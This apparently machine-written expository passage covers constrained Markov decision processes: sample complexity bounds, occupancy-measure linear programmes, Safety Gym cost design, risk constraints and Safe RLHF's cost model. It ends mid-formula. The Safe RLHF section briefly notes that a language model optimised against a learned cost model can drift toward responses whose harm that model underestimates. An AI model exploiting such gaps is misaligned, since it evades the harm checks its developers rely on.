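# Safe reinforcement learning with constrained Markov decision processes: how many episodes small violations and zero violation require

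## Constrained Markov decision processes and the two standards of constraint satisfaction

In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent learns from experience a rule of behaviour (a policy) that earns reward while keeping an expected cost under a limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that the agent can find a near-optimal policy within about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and within about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes if it may not exceed the limit at all. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\zeta$ measures how far below the limit a policy can keep the expected cost.

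These numbers are based on a model called the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, describes an agent that acts step by step in a partly random environment and tries to collect as much reward as it can. A CMDP adds a second quantity, the cost, which measures harm, and a limit on the total cost that the agent may incur on average. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of driving, where the car should reach its destination without leaving the road, speeding or hitting other cars. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of wireless sensor networks, where the limit applies to average power consumption. Whoever builds the system chooses what counts as a cost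 and where to set the limit, and the mathematics takes both as given.

### The model

In the episodic version of the model, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$ the agent is in one of $S$ states and chooses one of $A$ actions. Choosing action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r_h(s,a)$ and incurs a cost $c_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1. The agent then moves to state $s'$ with transition probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. A learning agent does not initially know these probabilities. Liu and colleagues and Vaswani and colleagues assume that it does know the rewards and costs, because estimating them is easier and does not change the leading terms of the bounds, as Vaswani and colleagues note.

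A policy $\pi$ gives, for every step and state, a probability for each action. It is deterministic if it always puts the whole probability on one action, and randomised otherwise. Every policy has two expected totals, both starting from the initial state $s_1$:

$$V_r^\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad V_c^\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The expectation averages over the randomness of the environment and over the agent's own. With a limit $b$ on expected cost, the CMDP is the problem

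$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le b,$$

and $V_r^*$ stands for the best reward that any policy within the limit can reach.

Some papers study a process that never ends and multiply rewards and costs at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If per-step rewards are between 0 and 1, their discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, plays roughly the same role as the horizon. Vaswani and colleagues use the discounted version and write the constraint as a "constraint reward" whose total must be at least $b$. Replacing that reward with a cost and flipping the inequality gives the form above.

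### One decision that calls for a coin

For example, an agent might make a single decision at the start of an episode of $H=10$ steps. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.5 at every step, for a total reward of 10 and a total cost of 5. Action 2 gives no reward and a cost of 0.1 at every step, for a total reward of 0 and a total cost of 1. The cost limit for the episode is $b=3$.

Always playing action 1 breaks the limit. Always playing action 2 respects it and earns nothing. Now suppose the agent plays action 1 with probability $p$. Its expected reward is $10p$ and its expected cost is $5p+(1-p)=1+4p$. The cost stays within 3 as long as $p\le 1/2$, and the reward grows with $p$, so the best policy tosses a fair coin: reward 5, cost exactly 3. The better of the two deterministic policies is a full 5 below the best that the agent can do within the limit. (The limit applies to the average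 only. Half of the episodes under the optimal policy still cost 5.)

Subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost from the reward gives an ordinary MDP in which the agent maximises $r-\lambda c$, but no value of this Lagrange multiplier makes the fair coin the unique optimal policy. In the example, action 1 gives 10 more reward than action 2 and 4 more cost, so the two actions tie at $\lambda=2.5$. Below 2.5 the agent always plays action 1, and above 2.5 it always plays action 2. At exactly 2.5 both actions score $-2.5$, so every value of $p$ is optimal, including values that break the limit.

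The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general version of this argument against a strong reading of computer scientist Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis", on which a single reward function is enough for any problem one might want an agent to solve. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. If a fixed Lagrange multiplier turned the constrained problem into an ordinary one, some deterministic policy would have to solve the constrained problem too, but some CMDPs have no deterministic solution. The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent no way to gain by changing theirs. Likewise, many policies tie with the optimal CMDP policy at the right multiplier, but the optimal one would still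 be right if the multiplier could change. Algorithms that use multipliers therefore keep adjusting them and average over the resulting policies.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

When the transition probabilities are known, backward induction solves an ordinary MDP. It finds the best action in every state at the last step, uses the values of those actions to find the best actions at the step before, and continues back to the first step. This works because the best way to continue from a state depends only on what can happen after it. Efroni and colleagues point out that a constraint can break this principle. The constraint limits the expected total cost over the whole episode, so the agent can incur more cost in one state if it incurs less in another.

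A two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the best behaviour in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in the other, even though the choices and their consequences stay the same. In the left state, the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it earns a reward of 1 at a cost of $-1$, which offsets cost incurred in the left state. Only the first step counts, and the expected cost may not exceed 0. If the agent starts on the left half of the time, it can always move right from there. If it starts there three quarters of the time, it must stay with probability 2/3, and if it always starts there, it can never move.

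The way round the difficulty is to choose directly how often each state and action should occur. The occupancy measure of a policy is the table of probabilities

$$q_h(s,a)=\Pr[s_h=s,\;a_h=a],$$

one entry for each step, state and action, $SAH$ in all. Expected reward is then the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$ over the table, and expected cost the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)$. Both are linear in $q$, whereas neither is linear in the policy's action probabilities, which multiply each other from step to step.

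A table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy if it meets a few conditions, and these are linear too. At step 1 all the probability sits on the initial state. At each later step, the probability of being in a state equals the probability that flows into it from the step before. No entry is negative. Put together, the constrained problem becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_q\;& \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\\
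\text{subject to}\;& \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le b,\\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } h\ge 2,\\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mathbb{1}\{s=s_1\}\quad\text{for all } s,\\
& q_h(s,a)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a linear programme, a type of problem for which fast and reliable solvers exist. To read a policy off the solution, divide each entry by the total for its state:

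$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} q_h(s,a')}.$$

The policy can choose any action in states that the agent never visits. In the running example, the programme has two unknowns, the probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the two actions. It maximises $10q_1$ subject to $5q_1+q_2\le 3$ and $q_1+q_2=1$. The solution is $q_1=q_2=1/2$, which is again the fair coin.

An agent cannot do better by remembering its past. For any policy, including one that uses history, the division formula turns its occupancy measure into a policy that looks only at the current state and has the same occupancy measure. Reward and cost depend only on the occupancy measure, so they are the same for both policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works through this proof for the discounted case and credits the result to a book. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the classical source,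 develops both the linear programme over occupancy measures and the approach through Lagrange multipliers. Later work on CMDPs, including the sample bounds, builds on it.

The geometry of the linear programme limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. A linear programme with a bounded feasible region has an optimal solution at one of the region's corners. Without the cost limit, these corners correspond to deterministic policies. The limit cuts the region and creates new corners along edges between two old ones, and a policy at such a new corner has to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives the general result for discounted problems: with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* gives a counterpart for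 long-run averages, where an agent under $K$ constraints never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. With a single limit, it is therefore enough to randomise between two actions in one state.

Even a policy that uses only one coin may be hard to defend to a customer or a regulator, and the blog post mentions accountability and explainability as concerns in applications such as autonomous driving. But requiring a deterministic policy can lose as much as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy, and it makes the computation harder. If randomised policies are allowed, checking whether any policy meets the limits means solving a system of linear inequalities. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the check is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. The post proves this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether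 a tour of a network can visit each point exactly once before returning to its start. The points become states, the links become actions, and each departure from the starting point earns a reward of 1. Two constraints can then fix the discounted total at the one value that arises when the agent returns exactly every $N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of points. A deterministic policy can achieve that value only by making the tour.

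### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Solving the linear programme requires the true transition probabilities. A learner has only estimates from finite data, so it cannot expect to find the exact optimal policy. In the example, the optimal policy is exactly at the limit, so any error in the wrong direction puts the agent over it. A guarantee for a learning algorithm therefore has to specify which errors are allowed, and the literature generally uses two standards. Under both, the policy $\hat\pi$ that the algorithm returns must meet the requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ that the user picks.

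Relaxed feasibility tolerates a small shortfall in reward and a small excess over the limit:

$$V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b+\varepsilon.$$

Strict feasibility tolerates the shortfall in reward only:

$$V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b.$$

Both standards use the same benchmark, $V_r^*$, which is the best reward achievable within the actual limit $b$. Using a single $\varepsilon$ for both tolerances is convenient, but Vaswani and colleagues note that the tolerances could differ.

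In the running example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the reward condition requires $10p\ge 4.5$, so $p$ must be at least 0.45. Relaxed feasibility caps the cost at 3.5, which allows $p$ up to 0.625, while strict feasibility caps it at 3, which allows $p$ only up to 0.5. The learner must therefore find a $p$ in an interval of width 0.175 under the relaxed standard and 0.05 under the strict standard.

How demanding the strict standard is depends on the Slater constant, the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach:

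$$\zeta=b-\min_\pi V_c^\pi.$$

The lowest-cost policy in the example always plays action 2 and has cost 1, so $\zeta=3-1=2$. If $b$ were 1.1, $\zeta$ would be 0.1, and the best policy would play action 1 only one time in forty. If $b$ were 1, $\zeta$ would be 0, and under the strict standard any mistake about which policy has the lowest cost would violate the constraint. The strict bound of Liu and colleagues contains $1/\zeta^2$, so halving $\zeta$ quadruples the bound on the number of episodes. Their relaxed bound does not contain $\zeta$.

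### Two ways of getting data

Sample complexity is the amount of data that suffices for a stated guarantee, and it depends on how the learner gets its data. Vaswani and colleagues study the setting with a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state drawn from the true probabilities. The learner can query it as often as it likes, and data is naturally measured in single transitions.

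With online access, the agent learns only from the episodes it runs, each starting at the initial state. To find out what happens in a remote state, it must first get there, which may be unlikely or costly. Data is therefore naturally counted in episodes. Liu and colleagues study this setting, which applies to robots and vehicles that learn in the field. They also observe that a generative model can be used to simulate whole episodes, one transition at a time. Any online algorithm can therefore run on a generative model, so a proof that some amount of simulator data is too little also applies to online learners.

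Online access brings up the question of what the agent does while it is still learning. Let $\pi^k$ be the policy it follows in episode $k$. Over $K$ episodes, regret adds up the reward that the agent gives away compared with the best policy within the limit, and cumulative violation adds up the excess of expected cost over the limit:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^*-V_r^{\pi^k}\big),\qquad \text{CV}(K)=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi^k}-b\big)\Big)_+ .$$

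The subscript plus means that a negative total counts as zero. Liu and colleagues use these definitions. Their version of cumulative violation adds the excesses across episodes before applying the plus, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. Efroni and colleagues also define a stricter version that takes the positive part of each episode's excess before adding them, and they describe the difference as one of "error cancellations".

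The difference can be large. Suppose the agent in the running example plays action 1 in every odd episode and action 2 in every even one, for 1,000 episodes. The expected costs alternate between 5 and 1 and average 3, which equals the limit, so cumulative violation with offsetting is 0. Without offsetting it is 1,000, an excess of 2 in each of 500 episodes. Regret is also 0, because an episode with action 1 breaks the limit and earns 5 more than the best policy within it, which cancels the 5 lost in the next episode.

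Offsetting violations in some episodes against slack in others does no harm when judging the final policy. The learner of Liu and colleagues returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the training policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. For example, a mixture of the 1,000 alternating policies is the fair-coin policy. A mixture's expected reward and cost are the averages over its members, so its shortfall in reward is $\text{Regret}(K)/K$ and its excess over the limit is at most $\text{CV}(K)/K$.

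### What learning costs without a constraint

To determine whether a constraint makes learning harder, we compare the constrained problem with the same problem without the cost. A lower bound of $\Omega(x)$ episodes means that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least a constant times $x$ episodes. An upper bound of $\tilde O(x)$ means that some algorithm needs at most $x$ episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

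In the discounted case with a generative model, the benchmark is about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions. Vaswani and colleagues cite algorithms that reach this rate and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithms.

In the episodic case with online access, the benchmark is about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability $1-\delta$ takes $\Omega\big((SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)\big)$ episodes in the worst case. The proof constructs a family of environments that are nearly impossible to tell apart. The agent begins in a waiting state, which it can leave at any step up to a deadline. It then walks down a branching tree to one of many leaves and takes an action there, which leads to a good or bad state where it stays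 until the episode ends. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step starting at a fixed step after the deadline, so waiting does not reduce the reward the agent can collect. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of time step, leaf and action, unknown to the agent, makes the good state slightly more likely.

The three powers of $H$ come from this construction. There are on the order of $HSA$ combinations to search, because the secret includes the moment of leaving, and each episode tests only one of them. The good state yields a total reward of order $H$, so an improvement of $\varepsilon$ in expected reward corresponds to a shift of only about $\varepsilon/H$ in probability. Detecting a shift of that size in a coin takes on the order of $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ tosses. Multiplying $HSA$ by $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ gives $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. Lowering $\delta$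 from 5% to 0.05% multiplies the bound by only about 2.5.

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, there is no hidden step to find, and Domingues and colleagues show that the lower bound drops to the order of $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The discounted benchmark counts transitions, while the episodic one counts episodes of $H$ transitions each, so the two differ even though their formulas match once $H$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. Because the discounted model uses the same transition probabilities at every step, its proper episodic counterpart is the $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ case, which amounts to $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. The episodic benchmark has a further factor of $H$ because it allows the transition probabilities to differ at each step.

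For the upper bound, several algorithms have regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt{SAH^3K})$. Dividing by $K$ and setting the result equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $K\approx SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, in line with the lower bound. Some of these guarantees become optimal only after an enormous number of episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this threshold the burn-in cost and criticizes earlier methods because real applications may never have enough data to get past it. Liu and colleagues credit this paper with achieving both the optimal rate and the optimal burn-in cost, and they adapt its techniques to the constrained problem.

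The logarithms hidden by the tilde are not always small either. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. The regret of UCBVI, a 2017 algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, grows like $\sqrt{SAH^3K\log(K)^2}$. For Euler, a 2019 algorithm, the logarithm inside the square root is raised to the power of 6. At a million episodes, the logarithms multiply the regret by about 14 for UCBVI and about 2,600 for Euler, before any constants. The paper presents the first algorithm whose expected regret matches the lower bound without a logarithm, provided $K$ is large enough. From it, the paper derives a method for finding a near-optimal policy that matches the bound of Domingues and colleagues up to constants in some regimes. These results are for problems without a cost limit, and the bounds of Liu and colleagues for CMDPs are still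 stated with the tilde.

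## Turning a safety requirement into a cost and a limit

To turn a safety requirement into a cost function and a limit, someone has to decide which events incur a cost, how much each one costs, over what period the costs add up, and how large the expected total may be. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, is a simple example of all four decisions. A robot moves through a cluttered area to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, and earns reward for progress on the task. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the tasks and argues that constraints should be the standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning.

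### Which events cost, how much and over what period

In Safety Gym, the robot can incur a cost by entering a marked danger zone, pressing the wrong button, or touching a fragile vase, a pillar or a moving object. The default cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combine all kinds of interaction into one signal, so a robot that touches a vase while standing in a danger zone incurs a cost of 1 for that step, not 2.

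If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the total is easy to interpret because it equals the number of unsafe steps. But it ignores severity. Brushing a pillar adds as much to the total as ramming it, and leaning on a vase for ten steps adds ten times as much as smashing it in one.

Grading the costs fixes this, but the designer must then decide how many minor events equal a serious one. If a collision has a cost of 1 and drifting out of the lane has a cost of 0.05, twenty drifts count as much as one collision, and the agent can trade one for the other. The sample bounds also assume that each step's cost is between 0 and 1, so the worst event gets 1 and everything else gets a fraction. If the worst event is a thousand times as bad as a common minor one, the minor event has a cost of 0.001. Under relaxed feasibility, a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$ then allows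 a hundred extra minor events per episode, or a 10% chance of one extra worst event.

Ray and colleagues limit the expected total cost of a 1,000-step episode to 25, so on average 2.5% of steps may be unsafe. Applying the same rate to shorter periods is stricter. A robot that is unsafe for the first 25 steps and safe afterwards meets the limit of 25 per 1,000 steps but would break a limit of 2.5 on each block of 100 steps.

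Discounting also changes the period that a cost limit covers, but less visibly. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark in the same family, defines the expected cost as a discounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same collision at the start. Discounting may suit rewards, since people often prefer to have them sooner, but it's harder to defend for injuries.

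The expectation also averages over starting conditions. Safety Gym rearranges the objects at random before every episode, so a robot can make up for unsafe behaviour in crowded layouts by being safe in easy ones. *CRAX* (2026), a more recent benchmark, defines the constraint to hold from every starting state, which rules out such offsetting.

### Where the limit sits

The Safety Gym software supplies costs but no limit, because Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the designer. They list their own limit, 25, among the hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter picks before training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a limit of 20 on Safety Gym tasks with the same kind of 0-or-1 cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still reports 25 as the native limit of the *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks. Using the same limit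 makes methods comparable, but a factory owner can't use that limit to determine how many unsafe steps are acceptable.

The limit also determines the Slater constant $\zeta$, which is the limit minus the lowest achievable cost. Suppose moving obstacles make an average of 4 unsafe steps per episode unavoidable. No policy can then meet a limit of 3, and only the most cautious behaviour meets a limit of 4, where $\zeta=0$. A limit of 5 gives $\zeta=1$ and a limit of 25 gives $\zeta=21$, so the strict bound is 441 times as large at 5 as at 25.

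Costs are never negative in this model, so $\zeta$ can't exceed the limit $b$. Requiring that harm never happen means setting $b=0$. Then $\zeta=0$ even if a perfectly safe policy exists, and the strict bound gives no finite number of episodes. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that $b$ is greater than 0.

A designer who wants more room between the minimum cost and the limit can raise the limit, which permits more harm, or lower the minimum cost, for example by giving the robot a reliable way to stop. The designer doesn't need to know $\zeta$ in advance, because Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2 with additional simulator queries.

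### A constraint or a penalty

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and train an ordinary agent. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's blog post announcing the benchmark, illustrates the difference using a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. The designer sets the fine directly in the penalty approach, but with a constraint the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

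Suppose a car can drive carefully, with 8 trips and 0.01 collisions a day, or recklessly, with 10 trips and 0.11 collisions a day. At 10 dollars a trip, reckless driving earns 20 dollars more a day and causes 0.1 more collisions, so the fine per collision has to exceed 200 dollars to make careful driving the better choice. If the fare doubles, the fine has to exceed 400 dollars, so a fine of 300 dollars is no longer enough. A limit of 0.05 collisions a day doesn't need to change. The designer can set the limit knowing only how much harm is acceptable, but setting the fine correctly requires knowing how much extra reward the agent can get per unit of harm, which depends on behaviour it hasn't learned yet.

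Ray and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. A designer can't check before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. They also object that a fixed penalty doesn't account for safety during training, even if the final policy avoids harm. A constraint on the final policy has the same limitation, and they acknowledge that the CMDP framework alone doesn't provide a way to explore safely.

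They also defend the constraint by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for power consumption or motor wear, but doubtful for collisions, because preventing one more is an improvement however few there are. An agent under a constraint gains nothing by going below the limit, so it will use the whole allowance whenever that earns more reward. Where harm has a known price, such as the repair bill for a scratched bumper, a penalty equal to that price may be the better model.

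### What a limit on expected cost permits

A limit on expected cost doesn't distinguish frequent mild harm from rare severe harm. Suppose each episode has 10 steps and the maximum cost per step is 1. One policy incurs no cost in 99% of episodes and the maximum cost at every step of the other 1%, so its expected cost per episode is $0.01\times 10=0.1$. Another policy incurs a cost of 0.01 at every step of every episode, which also totals 0.1 per episode. Both policies therefore satisfy a limit of 0.1. The table compares them on other quantities that a designer could limit instead.

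| Quantity | Rare severe harm | Steady mild harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost at each step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the total reaches 1 | 1% | 0% |
| Average total over the worst 5% of episodes | 2 | 0.1 |
| Largest possible total | 10 | 0.1 |
| Largest possible cost at one step | 1 | 0.01 |

Limiting the expected cost at every step prevents the agent from concentrating that cost in a few steps, but it still allows severe harm if the harm is rare enough to keep the expected cost within the limit.

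A cap on the probability of harm does separate the two policies. The designer has to say which states are unsafe and how likely the agent may be to enter any of them during an episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven types of constraint and describe this one as hard to solve directly. Most methods need an approximation or an extra assumption, such as known linear dynamics. A common substitute relies on the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps:

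$$\Pr[\text{some } s_h \text{ is unsafe}]\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr[s_h \text{ is unsafe}]=\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Limiting the right-hand side, which is an ordinary expected cost, to 0.02 therefore guarantees a probability of harm of at most 2%. But this substitute constraint is overly cautious. If the steps that cost 1 are the unsafe ones, the first policy in the example has a 1% probability of harm, which is within the 2% cap, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, which exceeds the 0.02 limit. A probability cap also ignores severity, since an episode with one unsafe step counts as much as one with ten.

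Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the total cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For the first policy, it is 10 at $\alpha=1\%$, 2 at $\alpha=5\%$ and 0.2 at $\alpha=50\%$, while for the second it is always 0.1. The designer has to choose $\alpha$ as well as the limit, and the first policy's CVaR depends heavily on that choice. The learner also has fewer episodes from which to estimate CVaR, because only 10 out of 1,000 fall in the worst 1%.

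*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single fraction by comparing whole cost distributions, using first-order stochastic dominance. For safety, one distribution dominates another if costs above any given threshold are never more likely under it. The paper also gives a weighted version, which controls a broad class of risk measures and lets the designer decide how much the worst outcomes count. The learner then has to get the whole distribution right, whereas a CMDP needs only its mean.

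The strictest requirements must hold with certainty. If the total cost must stay within $b$ in every episode, the agent can treat $b$ as a budget. Wachi and colleagues show that the total stays within $b$ exactly when each step's cost is no larger than the remaining budget. The agent must therefore track the remaining budget, because the right action in a given state can depend on it. By contrast, an agent under a limit on expected cost gains nothing from remembering its past. With costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 25, the remaining budget has 26 possible values, so adding it to the state can multiply the number of states by 26.

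A limit that must hold with certainty at every step suits applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. Before each action, the agent must know that the action is safe and that a safe action will be available afterwards. If every route has even a one-in-a-million chance of entering a harmful state, no policy complies. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring certainty usually makes the agent safer but lowers its reward, and that methods built for limits on individual steps typically try to keep the agent safe during training too.

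Limits on expected total cost remain popular mainly because expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected total reward, so a multiplier can combine the two into one unconstrained problem. The bounds from Liu and colleagues and Vaswani and colleagues apply to this kind of limit. A designer worried about rare catastrophes has to build that concern into the cost function or use a different kind of constraint, to which those bounds don't directly apply.

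### A cost for harmful text

No sensor can detect a harmful sentence, so language models need a different kind of cost signal. Developers often fine-tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) add a second model that scores harm. They describe their method as the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning.

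The cost model learns from two kinds of human judgement. Crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They also rank pairs of responses by harmlessness, separately from helpfulness. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, training minimises the average of

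$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the cost score, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and each label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term pushes the more harmful response's score above the other's. The remaining terms push the scores of harmful responses above 0 and those of harmless responses below 0.

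Dai and colleagues start by requiring every response to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible responses, they instead limit the average cost over prompts and responses. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and $-3$ in the other two.

In Safety Gym, a limit of 0 would rule out all harm, because safe steps cost 0 and nothing can offset an unsafe step. In *Safe RLHF*, harmless responses have negative costs, which offset the costs of harmful ones. Nine responses at $-4$ and one at $+6$ average $-3$, so a model that gives a clearly harmful answer one time in ten could still meet the stricter limit. Meeting the limit therefore doesn't show how often a model's responses are harmful, and Dai and colleagues measured that rate separately. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the final model's responses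 harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model.

"Safe RLHF" also compared the constraint with fixed penalties, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but were still worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations. This supports the argument that a good penalty is hard to guess, but seven values over such a wide range leave large gaps, so some other fixed penalty might still work.

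Later work keeps the separate cost model and changes other parts of the method:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds one. The definitions of relaxed and strict feasibility express the same idea with the probability $1-\delta$.
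- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier.
- Chittepu and colleagues replace the average with their condition on the whole cost distribution.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

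### Harm that the cost leaves out

A guarantee about expected cost covers only what the cost function measures. The easiest version of Safety Gym's goal task with danger zones also contains a vase, but hitting it adds no cost. A robot could hit the vase in every episode, record a cost of 0 and satisfy strict feasibility. If the vase stood on the shortest route to the goal, maximising reward would lead the robot into it. Safety Gym leaves the vase out of the cost function deliberately, to simplify the task, but an accidental omission would have the same effect.

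Smaller errors add up over the episode. Suppose the written cost understates the true harm by at most $\eta$ at each step. A policy that meets the limit on the written cost can then have a true expected cost of up to

$$b+H\eta.$$

With $b=25$, $H=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$, that is 35 instead of 25. More episodes don't reduce the excess, because they improve the learner's knowledge of the environment but don't correct the error in the cost function.

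Learned costs have errors of this kind too. In the second and third rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model put about 85% of test responses on the correct side of 0. When it ranked pairs by harmlessness, it agreed with the human ranking about 75% of the time. The human judgements were also noisy, as crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time. Test accuracy may also overstate the cost model's accuracy during training, since a language model optimised against it will drift towards helpful responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by collecting new responses and retraining the cost model in each round. From the second round on, they also included prompts written by researchers to provoke harmful answers.

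Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They argue that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, as *Safe RLHF* later did. They also conjecture that a separate cost function is easier to reuse, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Learning and reusing cost functions makes them easier to obtain and maintain, but doesn't help with harms that the designers and the people labelling the data failed to think of.

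## Learning from a simulator: the procedure and its sample bounds

Vaswani and colleagues give an algorithm that uses a generative model to find a good policy for a given cost and limit, under either relaxed or strict feasibility. It gathers all its data at the start, builds an estimated CMDP from them, and solves that CMDP by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. The main difference between the two standards is that the algorithm loosens the limit before solving for relaxed feasibility and tightens it for strict feasibility.

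### The procedure

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Query the simulator $N$ times for every state and action. The estimated probability $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the fraction of those $N$ queries that returned $s'$. This takes $SAN$ transitions, and the algorithm never asks for more.
2. Add a small random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and $\omega$, to the reward of every state and action. The result is the perturbed reward $r_p$.
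3. Replace the limit $b$ with a shifted limit $b'$, which is slightly above $b$ for relaxed feasibility and slightly below $b$ for strict feasibility.
4. Set $\lambda_0=0$ and run $T$ rounds. In round $t$, find the policy $\pi_t$ that maximises the expected total of $r_p-\lambda_t c$ in the estimated MDP, compute its expected cost there, and update the multiplier.
5. Return the mixture policy that picks one of $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_{T-1}$ with equal probability.

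The update in step 4 is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\text{round}\Big[\text{clip}\big(\lambda_t+\eta\,(\hat V_c^{\pi_t}-b')\big)\Big],$$

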